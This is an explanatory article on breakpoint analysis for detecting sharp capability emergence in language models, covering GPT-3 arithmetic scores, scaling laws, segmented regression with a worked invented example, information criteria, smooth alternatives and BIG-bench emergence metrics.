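# Detecting sharp capability emergence with breakpoint analysis: methods, pitfalls and the dispute over emergent abilities

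## What does it mean for a capability to appear sharply?

For years, developers improved language models mainly by making them larger. Many abilities improve gradually as models grow, but others seem to stay absent over a wide range of sizes and then appear quickly. Breakpoint analysis is a statistical method for testing that impression. An analyst plots a test score against model size, training progress or release date, fits straight segments to the points, and checks whether and where the slope changes.

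A much-discussed example comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper in which OpenAI introduced its GPT-3 models. The researchers trained eight versions, the largest with 1,400 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) as the smallest. They tested each one on the same 2,000 three-digit addition problems, with 50 solved examples in the prompt, and counted only exact answers as correct.

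| Parameters | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.15% |
| 350 million | 0.45% |
| 760 million | 0.30% |
| 1.3 billion | 0.55% |
| 2.7 billion | 0.75% |
| 6.7 billion | 0.90% |
| 13 billion | 8.40% |
| 175 billion | 80.4% |

A straight line fitted to the six smaller models' scores, plotted against the logarithm of parameter count, predicts a score of about 1.5% at 175 billion parameters. The largest model actually scored more than fifty times that. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers searched the training data for the 2,000 test problems and found only 17. The model's wrong answers also often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

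### Reading the curve

The 2,000 problems are a small benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule. A benchmark score is easier to interpret when compared with the chance level, which is the score guessing would get. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, each question has four options, so chance is 25%. In three-digit addition it is far lower, because the best single guess, 999, is right one time in a thousand, or about twice in 2,000 problems. The 6.7-billion-parameter model got 18 right, which is too few to be useful but nine times better than guessing, so even this well-known curve was not perfectly flat before it rose.

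The ceiling, at the other end, is the highest score the test allows. The largest GPT-3 model got every two-digit addition right, so a better model could not score higher.

Scale, the usual horizontal axis, is the size of the training effort, measured by parameters, amount of training data or computation. Researchers nearly always plot it on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. On a linear axis, the seven smaller GPT-3 models would crowd into the first 8% of the width. The logarithmic axis spreads them out, but more than a third of it lies between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, where there are no models. These eight points therefore can't show whether accuracy rose steadily across that gap or jumped somewhere inside it.

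What made the addition result so odd in 2020 was that another measure of the same kind of model was behaving very predictably. Pretraining loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. It falls with scale along a smooth curve, and the formula for that curve is a scaling law. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form, which in slightly simplified notation is

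$$L(p, d) = E + \frac{A}{p^{a}} + \frac{B}{d^{b}}$$

Here *p* is the number of parameters and *d* the amount of training data. *E* is a floor that no amount of scale removes, and the other two terms shrink as the model and its data grow. If the exponent *a* is 0.3, for example, ten times the parameters would halve the middle term. Each of these two terms, plotted alone on logarithmic axes, is a straight line, so researchers can fit the law to small models and extend it to large ones.

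The loss can change smoothly even when a skill does not, because the loss averages over an enormous range of text. Three-digit sums are a tiny fraction of that text, so a model's performance on them can change a great deal without moving the average much. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day.

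### Sharpness and unpredictability

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases similar to the GPT-3 curve and called them emergent abilities. Wei and colleagues define an ability as emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and add that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. They describe a typical curve in which performance is near random up to some threshold of scale, then well above random.

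One of their cases shows why it is hard to predict later performance from a flat line. In the Word in Context test, a model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance when the prompt held one example, and OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's basic design was at fault. Google's later PaLM model had the same general design. It also failed to beat chance at 62 billion parameters, but it did so at 540 billion.

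The definition does not specify how good a model must be before an ability counts as present. Wei and colleagues list three-digit addition and subtraction as emerging at 13 billion parameters, where GPT-3 still got more than nine additions in ten wrong. Requiring reliable arithmetic would have put the threshold at 175 billion. They also stress that the threshold for an ability is not fixed. On 14 tasks, a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not, possibly in part because PaLM had better training data. A breakpoint in parameters therefore applies only to a particular family of models and way of training them.

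The definition combines two claims: that a capability appears suddenly, and that its appearance is unpredictable. CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the one-sentence version mentions neither, although the paper's argument depends on both. A capability appears sharply if its score stays near chance over a range of scale and then rises steeply over a short further range. Whether anyone could have predicted that rise depends on the forecaster's data and methods as well as on the model.

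A change can be both sharp and predictable. Water boils abruptly, but at a known temperature. Something similar may be true of addition. CSET describes later work in which accuracy on individual digits rose smoothly, and researchers could use it to calculate the jump in accuracy on whole answers, though only after the jump was already known.

Scores are also often hard to predict even when they don't rise sharply. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 benchmark tasks from an earlier study. On 18 of them (39%), the score followed a simple function of pretraining loss that could be extrapolated from small models to large ones. The other 28 included tasks on which scores fell as the models improved, rose and then fell, or scattered so much that any trend was hard to extrapolate. Only some had the flat-then-steep shape, which the researchers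 labelled "breakthrough".

The 39% figure comes from one collection of models and may differ for others, and a task that fails this test could still follow a more complicated curve. A task's label can also change with the experiment. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend across one group of models because their losses covered too narrow a range, but the trend was visible across a wider range.

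### Three places to look for a break

When the horizontal axis is model size, each point is a separate model trained from scratch, and a break means that the larger models can do something the smaller ones cannot. There tend to be few points, because each requires a whole training run, and the models may differ in more than size. In their 2026 experiments, Lourie and colleagues found that small models are much more sensitive than large ones to hyperparameters, the settings (such as the learning rate) that researchers choose before training. Only 7.9% of the settings they tried came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Careless tuning could therefore make the small models worse than their size requires and bend the left end of the curve. All these models are far smaller than GPT-3, so it is unclear how much of this applies to the well-known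 examples.

An analyst can instead follow a single model through training by testing the checkpoints, or copies, that its developers save along the way. A break is then an event in that model's training. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, describes the best-known case, the formation of induction heads. These are components that detect a repeated sequence and continue it, so that after processing A B C and then A B again, the model predicts C. In the models that Catherine Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, induction heads formed after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. During the same window, the models became much better at using earlier parts of a passage to predict later ones, but the overall loss showed only a small bump.

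Checkpoints are easy to save, so the curve can have far more points than a comparison of model sizes. But they all come from one run, and a run with a different seed (the number that fixes its random choices) might have its break elsewhere. Barez and colleagues report that capabilities generally appear at similar stages across seeds, though some runs differ substantially.

When the axis is release date, each point is a frontier model, one of the most capable available at the time, and its makers may have changed the size, data and training method all at once. A break here means that the field's pace changed, which could happen because companies spent more or found a better technique, without any individual model crossing a threshold.

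A result on this axis can surprise forecasters without being a break in the trend. According to CSET, researchers' 2021 forecasts badly underestimated what language models would score on certain tests by 2022, though their next round of forecasts was much more accurate. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, on one measure, results from OpenAI's GPT-4 in early 2023 already beat the consensus forecast for 2025. Neither case shows that progress accelerated, because forecasters who expect slow progress will also underestimate a trend that is fast but steady.

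A capability can also show a break when plotted against one variable but not against another. If developers multiply their computation by the same factor every year, release date roughly tracks the logarithm of scale, and plotting a skill against either gives a similar curve. If that yearly factor increases, a skill that improves steadily with the logarithm of scale will bend upwards when plotted against time.

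### Four shapes

Analysts commonly sort these curves under four labels. A gradual curve rises by similar amounts each time scale is multiplied. The eight GPT-3 models also produced a curve of this kind when asked to restore words whose letters the researchers had rotated, improving almost without interruption from about 5% to 38%. A sharp curve, like the one for addition, stays near chance for a long stretch and then climbs steeply.

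A saturating curve flattens near the top, either because scores are close to the test's maximum or because the models have nearly reached the limit of their ability. On ReCoRD, a reading-comprehension test, GPT-3's score climbed from 69.8% to 88.9% over the first seven models, then rose only 0.1 percentage points with the eighth, even though that was by far the largest increase in size. One curve can take several shapes in turn. Two-digit addition stayed low for six models, jumped to 55.5% in the seventh and reached the ceiling in the eighth. An analyst who had tested only the last two sizes, or only larger models, would have described the curve quite differently.

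"Phase-transition-like" is the strongest of the four labels, and people use it loosely. In physics, a phase transition is a qualitative change of state at a critical value, as when water freezes. Wei and colleagues apply the term to a curve that stays flat and then rises, while Barez and colleagues use it for any qualitative shift in a model's behaviour or internal workings, whether or not it is discontinuous. The comparison with freezing suggests that the model has started to work in a new way, which a test score alone cannot establish. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, argue that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the older sense, which comes from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", and they look for a new mechanism inside the model. The boundaries between the four labels also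 depend on numerical rules that the analyst has to choose.

### Why forecasters care

Developers can test small models and early checkpoints before they finish a large one. If a dangerous ability grows gradually, those tests should reveal a weak version of it while there is still time to respond. CSET gives the example of models that suddenly become able to find and exploit critical software flaws, which would be harder to handle than if the ability developed in stages. The early evidence can be slight. A tester looking for signs of three-digit addition in the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 would have found 18 correct answers out of 2,000.

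A steep rise in capability need not be disastrous if people see it coming, because they can prepare. The worst case is one that nobody expected. A fitted breakpoint is evidence only about steepness, and researchers can usually detect it only after models on both sides of it have been trained. To learn whether the rise was foreseeable, they need forecasts made before the larger model existed.

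## How is a breakpoint fitted to a scaling curve?

The simplest broken curve is a pair of straight lines that meet at a corner. Researchers in medicine and ecology have fitted such curves for decades, usually to find the level of exposure at which some effect begins, and analysts of AI scaling have borrowed their tools. Muggeo (2008), in *segmented*, describes a widely used one, a package for the statistical language R. With one break, the model is

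$$y = a + b\,x + d\,\max(0,\; x - c) + \text{error}$$

Here *y* is the score and *x* is the logarithm of scale. If the logarithm is to base 10, adding one to *x* means ten times as much computation. The left-hand line has height *a* at *x* = 0 and slope *b*, in percentage points per tenfold increase. The next term is zero until *x* reaches the breakpoint *c*, then adds *d* points for each further unit of *x*, so the slope to the right of the break is *b* + *d*. The error is the variation that the two lines don't account for, such as chance differences between training runs or in the choice of test questions.

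Because the extra term is zero at *c*, the two lines meet there, so the fitted curve can bend at *c* but can't jump. To allow a jump, an analyst can fit an independent line on each side of *c*, which adds a fifth number for the size of the gap. Fong, Huang and colleagues (2017), in *chngpt*, call this the "stegmented" model, a cross between a step and a segmented line. They consider the choice between a kink and a jump especially difficult, because a jump can be a useful approximation to a sudden change even when the underlying process is continuous. Narula, Dey and Xie (2026), in *Change-Point Detection via Piecewise Linear Fitting Using MIP*, note that engineers sometimes have a physical reason to require the lines to meet. There is no such reason for benchmark scores, so the analyst has to decide whether to allow a jump.

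### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains eight models, each using ten times as much computation as the one before, from 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps). The developer tests them on questions with four options each, so random guessing would average 25%. The scores here are invented, and the last two columns give the predictions of two fits.

| FLOP | *x* | Score | Straight line | Corner at *x* = 3 |
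|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 0 | 25 | 13.0 | 25.3 |
| 10^19 | 1 | 26 | 21.9 | 25.4 |
| 10^20 | 2 | 25 | 30.7 | 25.5 |
| 10^21 | 3 | 26 | 39.6 | 25.5 |
| 10^22 | 4 | 40 | 48.4 | 40.4 |
| 10^23 | 5 | 55 | 57.3 | 55.2 |
| 10^24 | 6 | 70 | 66.1 | 70.0 |
| 10^25 | 7 | 85 | 75.0 | 84.8 |

Least squares picks the line that minimizes the sum of the squared misses, and a single straight line can be calculated directly. The average *x* is 3.5 and the average score is 44. Each model's difference from the average *x* is multiplied by its difference from the average score, and the eight products add up to 372. The squared differences from the average *x* add up to 42. The slope is 372/42 = 8.86 points per tenfold increase, and the line's height at *x* = 0 is 44 − 8.86 × 3.5 = 13. The line fits badly. Its predicted score is far below chance for the smallest model and almost 14 points too high for the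 fourth, and the squared misses add up to 569.

The model with a corner has no such formula when *c* is unknown. Once *c* is fixed, though, the term max(0, *x* − *c*) is another column of numbers, and ordinary least squares can handle it. Grid search therefore tries several candidate values of *c*, fits the other parameters for each one, and keeps the candidate with the smallest squared error. *First-passage-based boundary estimation in functional data* (Kuzu and Celik, 2026) sets out this procedure in three equations.

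Take *c* = 3. The new column is 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, with an average of 1.25. Applying the same sums of products to both columns gives two equations in two unknowns:

$$42\,b + 25\,d = 372, \qquad 25\,b + 17.5\,d = 260$$

The solution is *b* = 0.09 and *d* = 14.73, so the slope is almost zero before the corner and 14.8 after it. The starting height is *a* = 44 − 3.5*b* − 1.25*d* = 25.3, close to chance. All eight predictions are within 0.7 points of the observed values, and the squared error falls from 569 to 1.1.

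Repeating this for the other whole numbers gives the following.

| Candidate *c* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 322 | 110 | 1.1 | 90 | 239 | 398 |

The end values, 0 and 7, are not candidates because they would leave no models on one side of the corner. More generally, *Improved identification of breakpoints in piecewise regression and its applications* (2024) requires each segment to contain at least two distinct data points, since a single point does not determine a slope.

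The best value on the list is *c* = 3, but the list contained only whole numbers. *MSR-CP* (2026), a study of rainfall in West Bengal, points out that grid search can only return one of the values the analyst chose to try. The remedy here is a finer grid, which takes almost no computation with eight models. Steps of 0.01 would put the corner at 3.05, with a squared error of 0.80.

### Muggeo's iterative method

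Grid search becomes slow when there are many data points or several breaks, because the number of combinations multiplies. Muggeo's package uses a shortcut. It starts from a guess for *c* and temporarily allows the two lines to come apart there:

$$y = a + b\,x + d\,\max(0,\; x - c) - g\cdot \mathbf{1}(x > c) + \text{error}$$

The symbol **1**(*x* > *c*) equals one to the right of the guess and zero elsewhere, so *g* measures the gap between the lines at *c*. If the guess is right, the lines meet there and *g* is zero. Otherwise, they meet *g*/*d* away from the guess, because their slopes differ by *d*. The program moves the guess to *c* + *g*/*d* and fits again, repeating until the gap is almost zero.

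In the example, starting at *c* = 3 gives a left-hand line of 25.2 + 0.2*x* and a right-hand line of 15*x* − 20. At *x* = 3 the lines are at 25.8 and 25.0, so the gap is 0.8. The slope changes by 14.8, so the new guess is 3 + 0.8/14.8 = 3.05. The lines cross there, so the search ends after one update. A poor starting guess of *c* = 5 takes three basic updates, which move it to 4.12, then 3.53, then 3.05.

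With real data, the squared error can have several dips when plotted against *c*, and an iterative search may settle in one that isn't the deepest. The search may also never settle. In one of Muggeo's examples, on plant growth, the error alternated between two values for 30 rounds. He recommends trying several starting points. The package now automatically refits the model to random resamples of the data and uses the results as new starting points, according to its current manual, Muggeo's *Regression Models with Break-Points / Change-Points Estimation (with Possibly Random Effects)* (2026).

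An exhaustive grid search is safer for a handful of AI models because it needs no starting guess and cannot get stuck in a local minimum. Fong and colleagues offer one in their package, with up to 500 candidate breakpoints by default. The faster methods are more useful for long training runs with hundreds of checkpoints. Narula and colleagues use integer programming to find the best positions for several breaks at once, whether or not the fitted lines meet at the breaks.

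### How precise is the breakpoint?

The iterative method also provides a confidence interval for *c*. Since each correction to the guess is *g*/*d*, uncertainty about the gap translates into uncertainty about the position. When the gap has closed, the standard error of *c* is

$$\mathrm{SE}(c) = \frac{\mathrm{SE}(g)}{|d|}$$

and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. Statisticians call this the delta method. The formula implies that a sharper change of slope is easier to locate, because the same vertical uncertainty covers a shorter horizontal distance.

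In the example, the standard error of the gap is 0.66 points and the slope changes by 14.8, so the standard error of *c* is 0.045. The interval runs from 2.97 to 3.14, or from about 0.9 × 10^21 to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. This is a little too narrow, because the multiplier 1.96 suits large samples and fitting four numbers leaves only four spare data points. The usual small-sample multiplier, 2.78, widens the interval to 2.93–3.18.

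The invented scores lie almost perfectly on two lines, and intervals from real data are usually much wider. Muggeo fitted a breakpoint to the rate of Down syndrome births in 30 age groups of mothers. The risk turned upwards at 31.1 years, with an interval of roughly 29.7 to 32.5. Fong and colleagues looked for the antibody level above which mothers with HIV were less likely to pass the virus to their babies. Even with data on 236 mothers, their estimate of 7.4 on a logarithmic scale had an interval of 5.5 to 8.2.

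Prior knowledge can narrow the interval. When Muggeo assumed that the risk was flat before the break, the standard error fell from 0.72 to 0.55 years. On a multiple-choice test, the equivalent assumption is that all models below the break are guessing. In the eight-model example, forcing the left-hand line to be flat moves the breakpoint to 3.03 and reduces its standard error from 0.045 to 0.039. The narrower interval is justified only if the assumption is true, and it may not be, since GPT-3's addition scores rose slowly before they jumped.

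Statisticians have also disagreed about how far to trust these intervals. In 2017 Fong and colleagues criticised *segmented* for ignoring uncertainty about the breakpoint, although Muggeo had presented his method in 2008 as accounting for it. In his 2026 manual, Muggeo offers two alternatives to the delta method and warns that the delta interval is reliable only when the kink is clear-cut. Fong and colleagues' package can compute intervals designed to remain valid even if the true curve has no kink. This is a sensible precaution for scaling curves, because the kink is usually assumed for convenience and not predicted by a theory.

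### Is the corner worth its extra parameters?

A model with a corner can never fit worse than a straight line, since setting *d* to zero gives the straight line back. A lower squared error therefore proves little by itself. Nor does an ordinary significance test on *d* settle the matter, because the search for *c* has already picked the place where *d* looks most impressive. Analysts often compare the models with the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, which adds a penalty for each fitted number:

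$$\mathrm{BIC} = n \ln\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SSE}}{n}\right) + k \ln n$$

SSE is the sum of squared errors, *n* is the number of data points and *k* is the number of fitted parameters. Lower values are better, and only the differences between them matter, so negative values have no special meaning.

The straight line has two parameters, *a* and *b*. Its BIC is 8 × ln(569/8) + 2 × ln 8, or 34.1 + 4.2 = 38.3. The model with a corner has four, including *c*, because the analyst fitted *c* to the data along with the slopes. With *c* = 3, its BIC is 8 × ln(1.09/8) + 4 × ln 8, or −15.9 + 8.3 = −7.6. This is about 46 lower than the line's BIC, so the model with a corner is preferable. Leaving *c* out of the count would lower its BIC by a further 2.1, which makes no difference here but could change the result of a close comparison.

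Moving the corner to its best position, 3.05, improves the BIC to −10.1. Two unjoined lines have the same squared error, 0.80, because the best independent lines happen to cross between the fourth and fifth models. Their fifth parameter therefore doesn't reduce the error, and their BIC is −8.0. Fixing the floor as flat removes a parameter and gives a BIC of −10.4, the best by a small margin. These data support a corner without a jump, but the 0.3 difference between the flat and sloped floors is too small to show whether the floor has a slight slope.

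The right penalty for a breakpoint is debatable. Joinpoint, a program from the US National Cancer Institute for finding changes in trends, offers several versions of the criterion. Its ordinary BIC counts two parameters for each break, its position and the change in slope. The institute's *Data Dependent Selection (DDS)* page also lists BIC3, whose harsher penalty amounts to counting three. In the eight-model example, BIC3 would raise the corner's value from −10.1 to −8.0, still far below the straight line's 38.3.

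The same criterion can be used to choose the number of breaks. In *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning*, Machnio, Nielsen and Mehdipour Ghazi (2026) fit piecewise-linear curves to several measurements of the training process for image classifiers trained with growing amounts of labelled data. They use BIC to choose the number and location of the breaks in each curve.

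### Floor, rise and plateau

Most benchmarks have a ceiling, so a full capability curve often needs three segments: a floor near chance, a steep rise and a plateau. The model gains a second corner,

$$y = a + b\,x + d_1\max(0,\; x - c_1) + d_2\max(0,\; x - c_2) + \text{error}$$

and the three slopes are *b*, *b* + *d*₁ and *b* + *d*₁ + *d*₂. On a curve that levels off, *d*₂ is negative. The estimation works as before, except that the grid now consists of pairs of candidates. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, use fits of this family on training curves, taking the first corner as the moment when induction heads emerge.

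Fitting one corner to a curve that needs two can misplace that corner and distort the slope after it. Suppose the developer in the example trains three more models, at 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP, and they score 95, 96 and 95. The first eight scores are unchanged, but the best single corner moves from 3.05 to 2.30, or almost six times less computation. The slope after it drops from 15 to 10.7 because one line now covers both the climb and the plateau.

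Allowing a jump makes the problem worse. The best-fitting pair of unjoined lines has a gap of about 22 points between the fifth and sixth models. The observed score rises by 15 points there, the same as at each of the next two steps, so the jump is an artifact of fitting the wrong function.

| Model for the eleven scores | Parameters | Squared error | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 740 | 51.1 |
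| One corner | 4 | 412 | 49.4 |
| Two unjoined lines | 5 | 308 | 48.6 |
| Three joined segments | 6 | 1.5 | −7.8 |

A fit with two corners places them at 3.05 and 7.69 and removes nearly all the error. An analyst who adds corners one at a time and stops when the improvement looks small might never try a second, because the first improves the BIC by less than 2.

Fitting six parameters takes a lot of data. Tomal and Ciborowski, in *Statistical methods for estimating ecological breakpoints and prediction intervals*, fitted this model to 30 wetlands around the Great Lakes, comparing the health of the fish community with the intensity of nearby farming. The curve was level, then fell steeply, then levelled off again, like a capability curve upside down. They estimated the breakpoints at 0.26 and 0.49 on a farming scale from 0 to 1, with intervals of 0.20–0.33 and 0.39–0.59. The slopes were much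 less certain, and the middle segment could have fallen by anywhere from about 50 to 270 points per unit, a fivefold range. Few AI scaling studies have as many as 30 models of the same family.

### Smooth alternatives

Straight segments are easy to interpret, but they can't be literally right for a percentage score. In the eight-model example, the rising line reaches 100% at 10^26 FLOP and would go on past it. The usual remedy is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve:

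$$y = L + \frac{U - L}{1 + e^{-s(x - m)}}$$

*L* is the floor, *U* the ceiling, *m* the midpoint of the rise and *s* its steepness. The curve is steepest at *m*, where its slope is *s*(*U* − *L*)/4. It has no breakpoint, so an analyst who wants a threshold has to define one, such as the scale at which the curve is a tenth of the way from *L* to *U*.

A sigmoid assumes that the bend where the score leaves the floor mirrors the bend where it approaches the ceiling. If *L* is set to chance and *U* to a perfect score, only two parameters remain to be fitted. Fitted this way to the eight models, the curve has its midpoint at about 5.5 and a squared error of 35. Its main error is rising too early, predicting 30.5% for the fourth model, which scored 26%. Its BIC is 16, which is better than the straight line's but much worse than the corner's. The invented scores bend unusually abruptly, so this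 result doesn't count against sigmoids in general.

Many tests also have a ceiling below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have wrong answer keys. The analyst then has to estimate *U*, which is possible only if some models have begun to level off. None of the eight models has, so raising the ceiling and moving the midpoint later would barely change the fit.

The bent cable keeps the straight lines and rounds off the corner. Ferreira and Zocchi (2020), in *A family of smooth piecewise-linear models with probabilistic interpretations*, give the formula. It replaces max(0, *x* − *c*) with a piece of a parabola over a distance *w* on either side of the break:

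$$y = a + b\,x + d\,q(x), \qquad q(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & x < c - w \\[2pt] \dfrac{(x - c + w)^2}{4w} & c - w \le x \le c + w \\[6pt] x - c & x > c + w \end{cases}$$

As *w* approaches zero, the bend becomes a sharp corner. The corner model assumes the change is abrupt, but this fifth parameter measures how abrupt it is. The bend is symmetrical, although Ferreira and Zocchi also describe versions that allow asymmetry.

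They also interpret the bent cable as the exact average of sharp curves whose breakpoints are equally likely to fall anywhere between *c* − *w* and *c* + *w*. A benchmark score is also an average, over many questions and sometimes over several training runs. If models began to solve each type of question at a slightly different scale, the overall score would have a rounded bend even though the curve for each type had a sharp corner.

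To estimate *w*, an analyst needs models inside the bend, and a series of models spaced a factor of ten apart in computation rarely includes them. In the example, rounding the corner at 3.05 over a tenfold range of computation (*w* = 0.5) would raise the fourth model's predicted score by only about 1.5 points and leave the other seven unchanged. On a 1,000-question test, a score of 26% has a standard error of 1.4 points from the sampling of questions alone, so an analyst could hardly distinguish a corner from a bend that wide with those eight models.

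The broken neural scaling law, which Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed in 2022, was designed for machine learning. It extends the ordinary scaling law, in which the loss or error falls as a power of scale, by letting the power change at one or more breaks. In slightly altered notation, with *s* now standing for scale itself and not its logarithm,

$$y = E + A\,s^{-q_0}\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \left(\frac{s}{s_i}\right)^{1/w_i}\right)^{-q_i w_i}$$

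*E* is the limit the error approaches, *A* sets the overall height, and *q*₀ is the initial rate of decline. Each break has a position *s*ᵢ, a change of rate *q*ᵢ and a width *w*ᵢ. Well below the first break, the bracket is close to one and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent *q*₀. Well above the break, the exponent is *q*₀ + *q*₁.

The formula looks unrelated to the corner model, but taking logarithms reveals the connection:

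$$\ln(y - E) = \ln A - q_0 \ln s - \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\, w_i \ln\!\left(1 + \left(\frac{s}{s_i}\right)^{1/w_i}\right)$$

When *w*ᵢ is small, the part multiplied by *q*ᵢ is almost exactly max(0, ln *s* − ln *s*ᵢ). The law is therefore a piecewise-linear model with rounded corners, with scale and error both on logarithmic axes. It assumes a power law between breaks, whereas the corner model assumes a fixed gain in points each time scale is multiplied by a given factor. When the law is applied to the error rate on a test, a single break can cover all three stages, because the limit *E* acts as the plateau. This flexibility requires three parameters, plus three more for every break.

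### How many models does each curve need?

| Curve | Parameters | Spare data points with eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2 | 6 |
| Sigmoid, floor and ceiling known | 2 | 6 |
| Flat floor, then a corner | 3 | 5 |
| One corner | 4 | 4 |
| Sigmoid, everything estimated | 4 | 4 |
| Two unjoined lines | 5 | 3 |
| Bent cable | 5 | 3 |
| Three joined segments | 6 | 2 |
| Broken scaling law, one break | 6 | 2 |
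| Broken scaling law, two breaks | 9 | none |

Fitting a curve requires at least as many data points as the curve has parameters. With exactly that many, the curve can usually pass through every point, so the fit doesn't test whether its shape is right. The points also have to fall on the right parts of the curve. Estimating a segment's slope takes at least two points on that segment, and checking that the segment is straight takes a third. Estimating a plateau or a rounded bend requires models that fall within it.

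The GPT-3 addition scores have eight data points but do not meet this requirement. Fitting two connected lines to them puts the break at about 10 billion parameters, between the sixth and seventh models. Beyond the break, the fitted accuracy rises 64 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Only two models, at 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, are larger than the break, so the rising line passes through both exactly, whatever the accuracy at sizes in between.

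## How does a fitted curve get called gradual, sharp, phase-transition-like or saturating?

A fit gives an analyst slopes, a breakpoint and perhaps a plateau, but there seem to be no standard cut-offs for calling the result gradual, sharp, phase-transition-like or saturating. According to Berti and colleagues, researchers don't even agree on what emergence means. *Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (2026) offers a formal definition but leaves researchers to choose the statistical test for each experiment. The definition requires only that they fix the test before analysing the data, and that the model also improve on a separate task held back for checking.

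Some studies fix their thresholds in advance. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) counted a model as able to copy a repeated sequence once its advantage on the repeated part reached 2.0 nats, meaning it made the right tokens about 7.4 times as probable. The study then applied the same threshold to two previously untested model families. This is good practice, but a threshold in nats can't be applied to a curve of exam scores.

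### Why the slope ratio breaks down

An obvious measure of sharpness is the slope ratio, the slope after the breakpoint divided by the slope before it. In the eight-model example, the invented scores stay near 25% for four models and then climb to 85%. With the breakpoint at *x* = 3, the slopes are 0.09 and 14.82 points per tenfold increase in computation, a ratio of 163. Moving the breakpoint to its best position, 3.05, changes the slopes to 0.2 and 15 and cuts the ratio to 75.

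Suppose the smallest model had scored 27% instead of 25%, a difference that could easily come from the choice of questions. With the corner at 3, the first slope becomes −0.45 and the ratio becomes −33. The later slope barely changes, from 14.82 to 14.91.

The ratio is unstable because its denominator, the slope of the first segment, could be zero. The standard error of that slope is about 0.21, more than twice the slope. Its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.5 to 0.7, so the ratio could be anything above about 22 or below about −30. Sharp emergence requires a flat first segment, so the ratio is least reliable on the curves people most want to classify. The change in slope is much more stable, at 14.7 with the original scores and 15.4 with the altered one.

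A high ratio also doesn't mean the later segment is steep. If the slope rose from 0.01 to 0.5 points per tenfold increase, the ratio would be 50, but climbing from 25% to 100% would take 150 tenfold increases.

### An illustrative rule

A usable rule therefore has to combine several measurements. The rule below is only an illustration, with arbitrary cut-offs that nobody has validated. It compares the later slope with the upper end of the earlier slope's 95% interval, to avoid dividing by a slope near zero.

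| Label | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Gradual | The score rises, and either a broken line improves the BIC by less than 6 or the slopes differ by less than a factor of four |
| Sharp | Scores before the break are near chance; the later slope is at least four times the highest plausible earlier slope and would cover the distance from chance to ceiling in under two tenfold increases |
| Delayed | As for sharp, but the rise needs two or more tenfold increases |
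| Saturating | The last slope is less than a quarter of the one before it |
| Unresolved | A segment that the label depends on has fewer than three models |

"Near chance" here means within 5% of the distance from chance to ceiling, or 3.75 points on a test with four options per question. If two unjoined lines improve the BIC by at least 6 over joined ones, the analyst reports a jump. The jump's exact width is unknown, but it is smaller than the gap between the models on either side. The jump therefore counts as sharp only if those models are less than a factor of 100 apart and it covers most of the distance to the ceiling.

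The eight-model curve counts as delayed. Its corner is clear, with a BIC advantage of 48 over a straight line. But the score then rises only 15 points per tenfold increase in computation, so going from 25% to 100% would take five such increases, or 100,000 times as much computation. If three more models scored 95%, 96% and 95%, the curve would count as delayed and then saturating.

The shape of GPT-3's three-digit addition curve is unresolved because only two models lie beyond the break. Even if more models fell on the same line, the label would depend on an arbitrary width limit. The line would cover the whole range in about 1.6 tenfold increases in parameters, which is too wide for a limit of one. The width also depends on the axis. If developers add training data in proportion to parameters, ten times the parameters means about a hundred times the computation, so the same rise looks twice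 as wide on a computation axis.

### BIG-bench's two scores

BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests contributed by hundreds of researchers, came with two measures that need no fitted line. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, give the formulas. With the models in order of size and *y*ᵢ as the score of the *i*th, linearity *L* and breakthroughness *B* are

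$$L = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{mean}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}, \qquad B = \frac{I}{\sqrt{\operatorname{median}\,(y_{i+1}-y_i)^2}}$$

*I* is the highest score minus the lowest, negated if the highest score came from a smaller model than the lowest did. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues later used the second formula under the name "emergence score" in a survey of BIG-bench's metrics.

If four models score 5, 10, 20 and 90, the range is 85 and the steps between neighbours are 5, 10 and 70. The median squared step is 100, and dividing the range by its root, 10, gives a breakthroughness of 8.5. Linearity uses the mean squared step instead, which the 70-point step raises so much that its root is about 41, giving a linearity of only 2.1. Breakthroughness is high when most steps are small and a few are large, because a single big jump has little effect on the median.

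| Scores | Linearity | Breakthroughness |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20, 90 | 2.1 | 8.5 |
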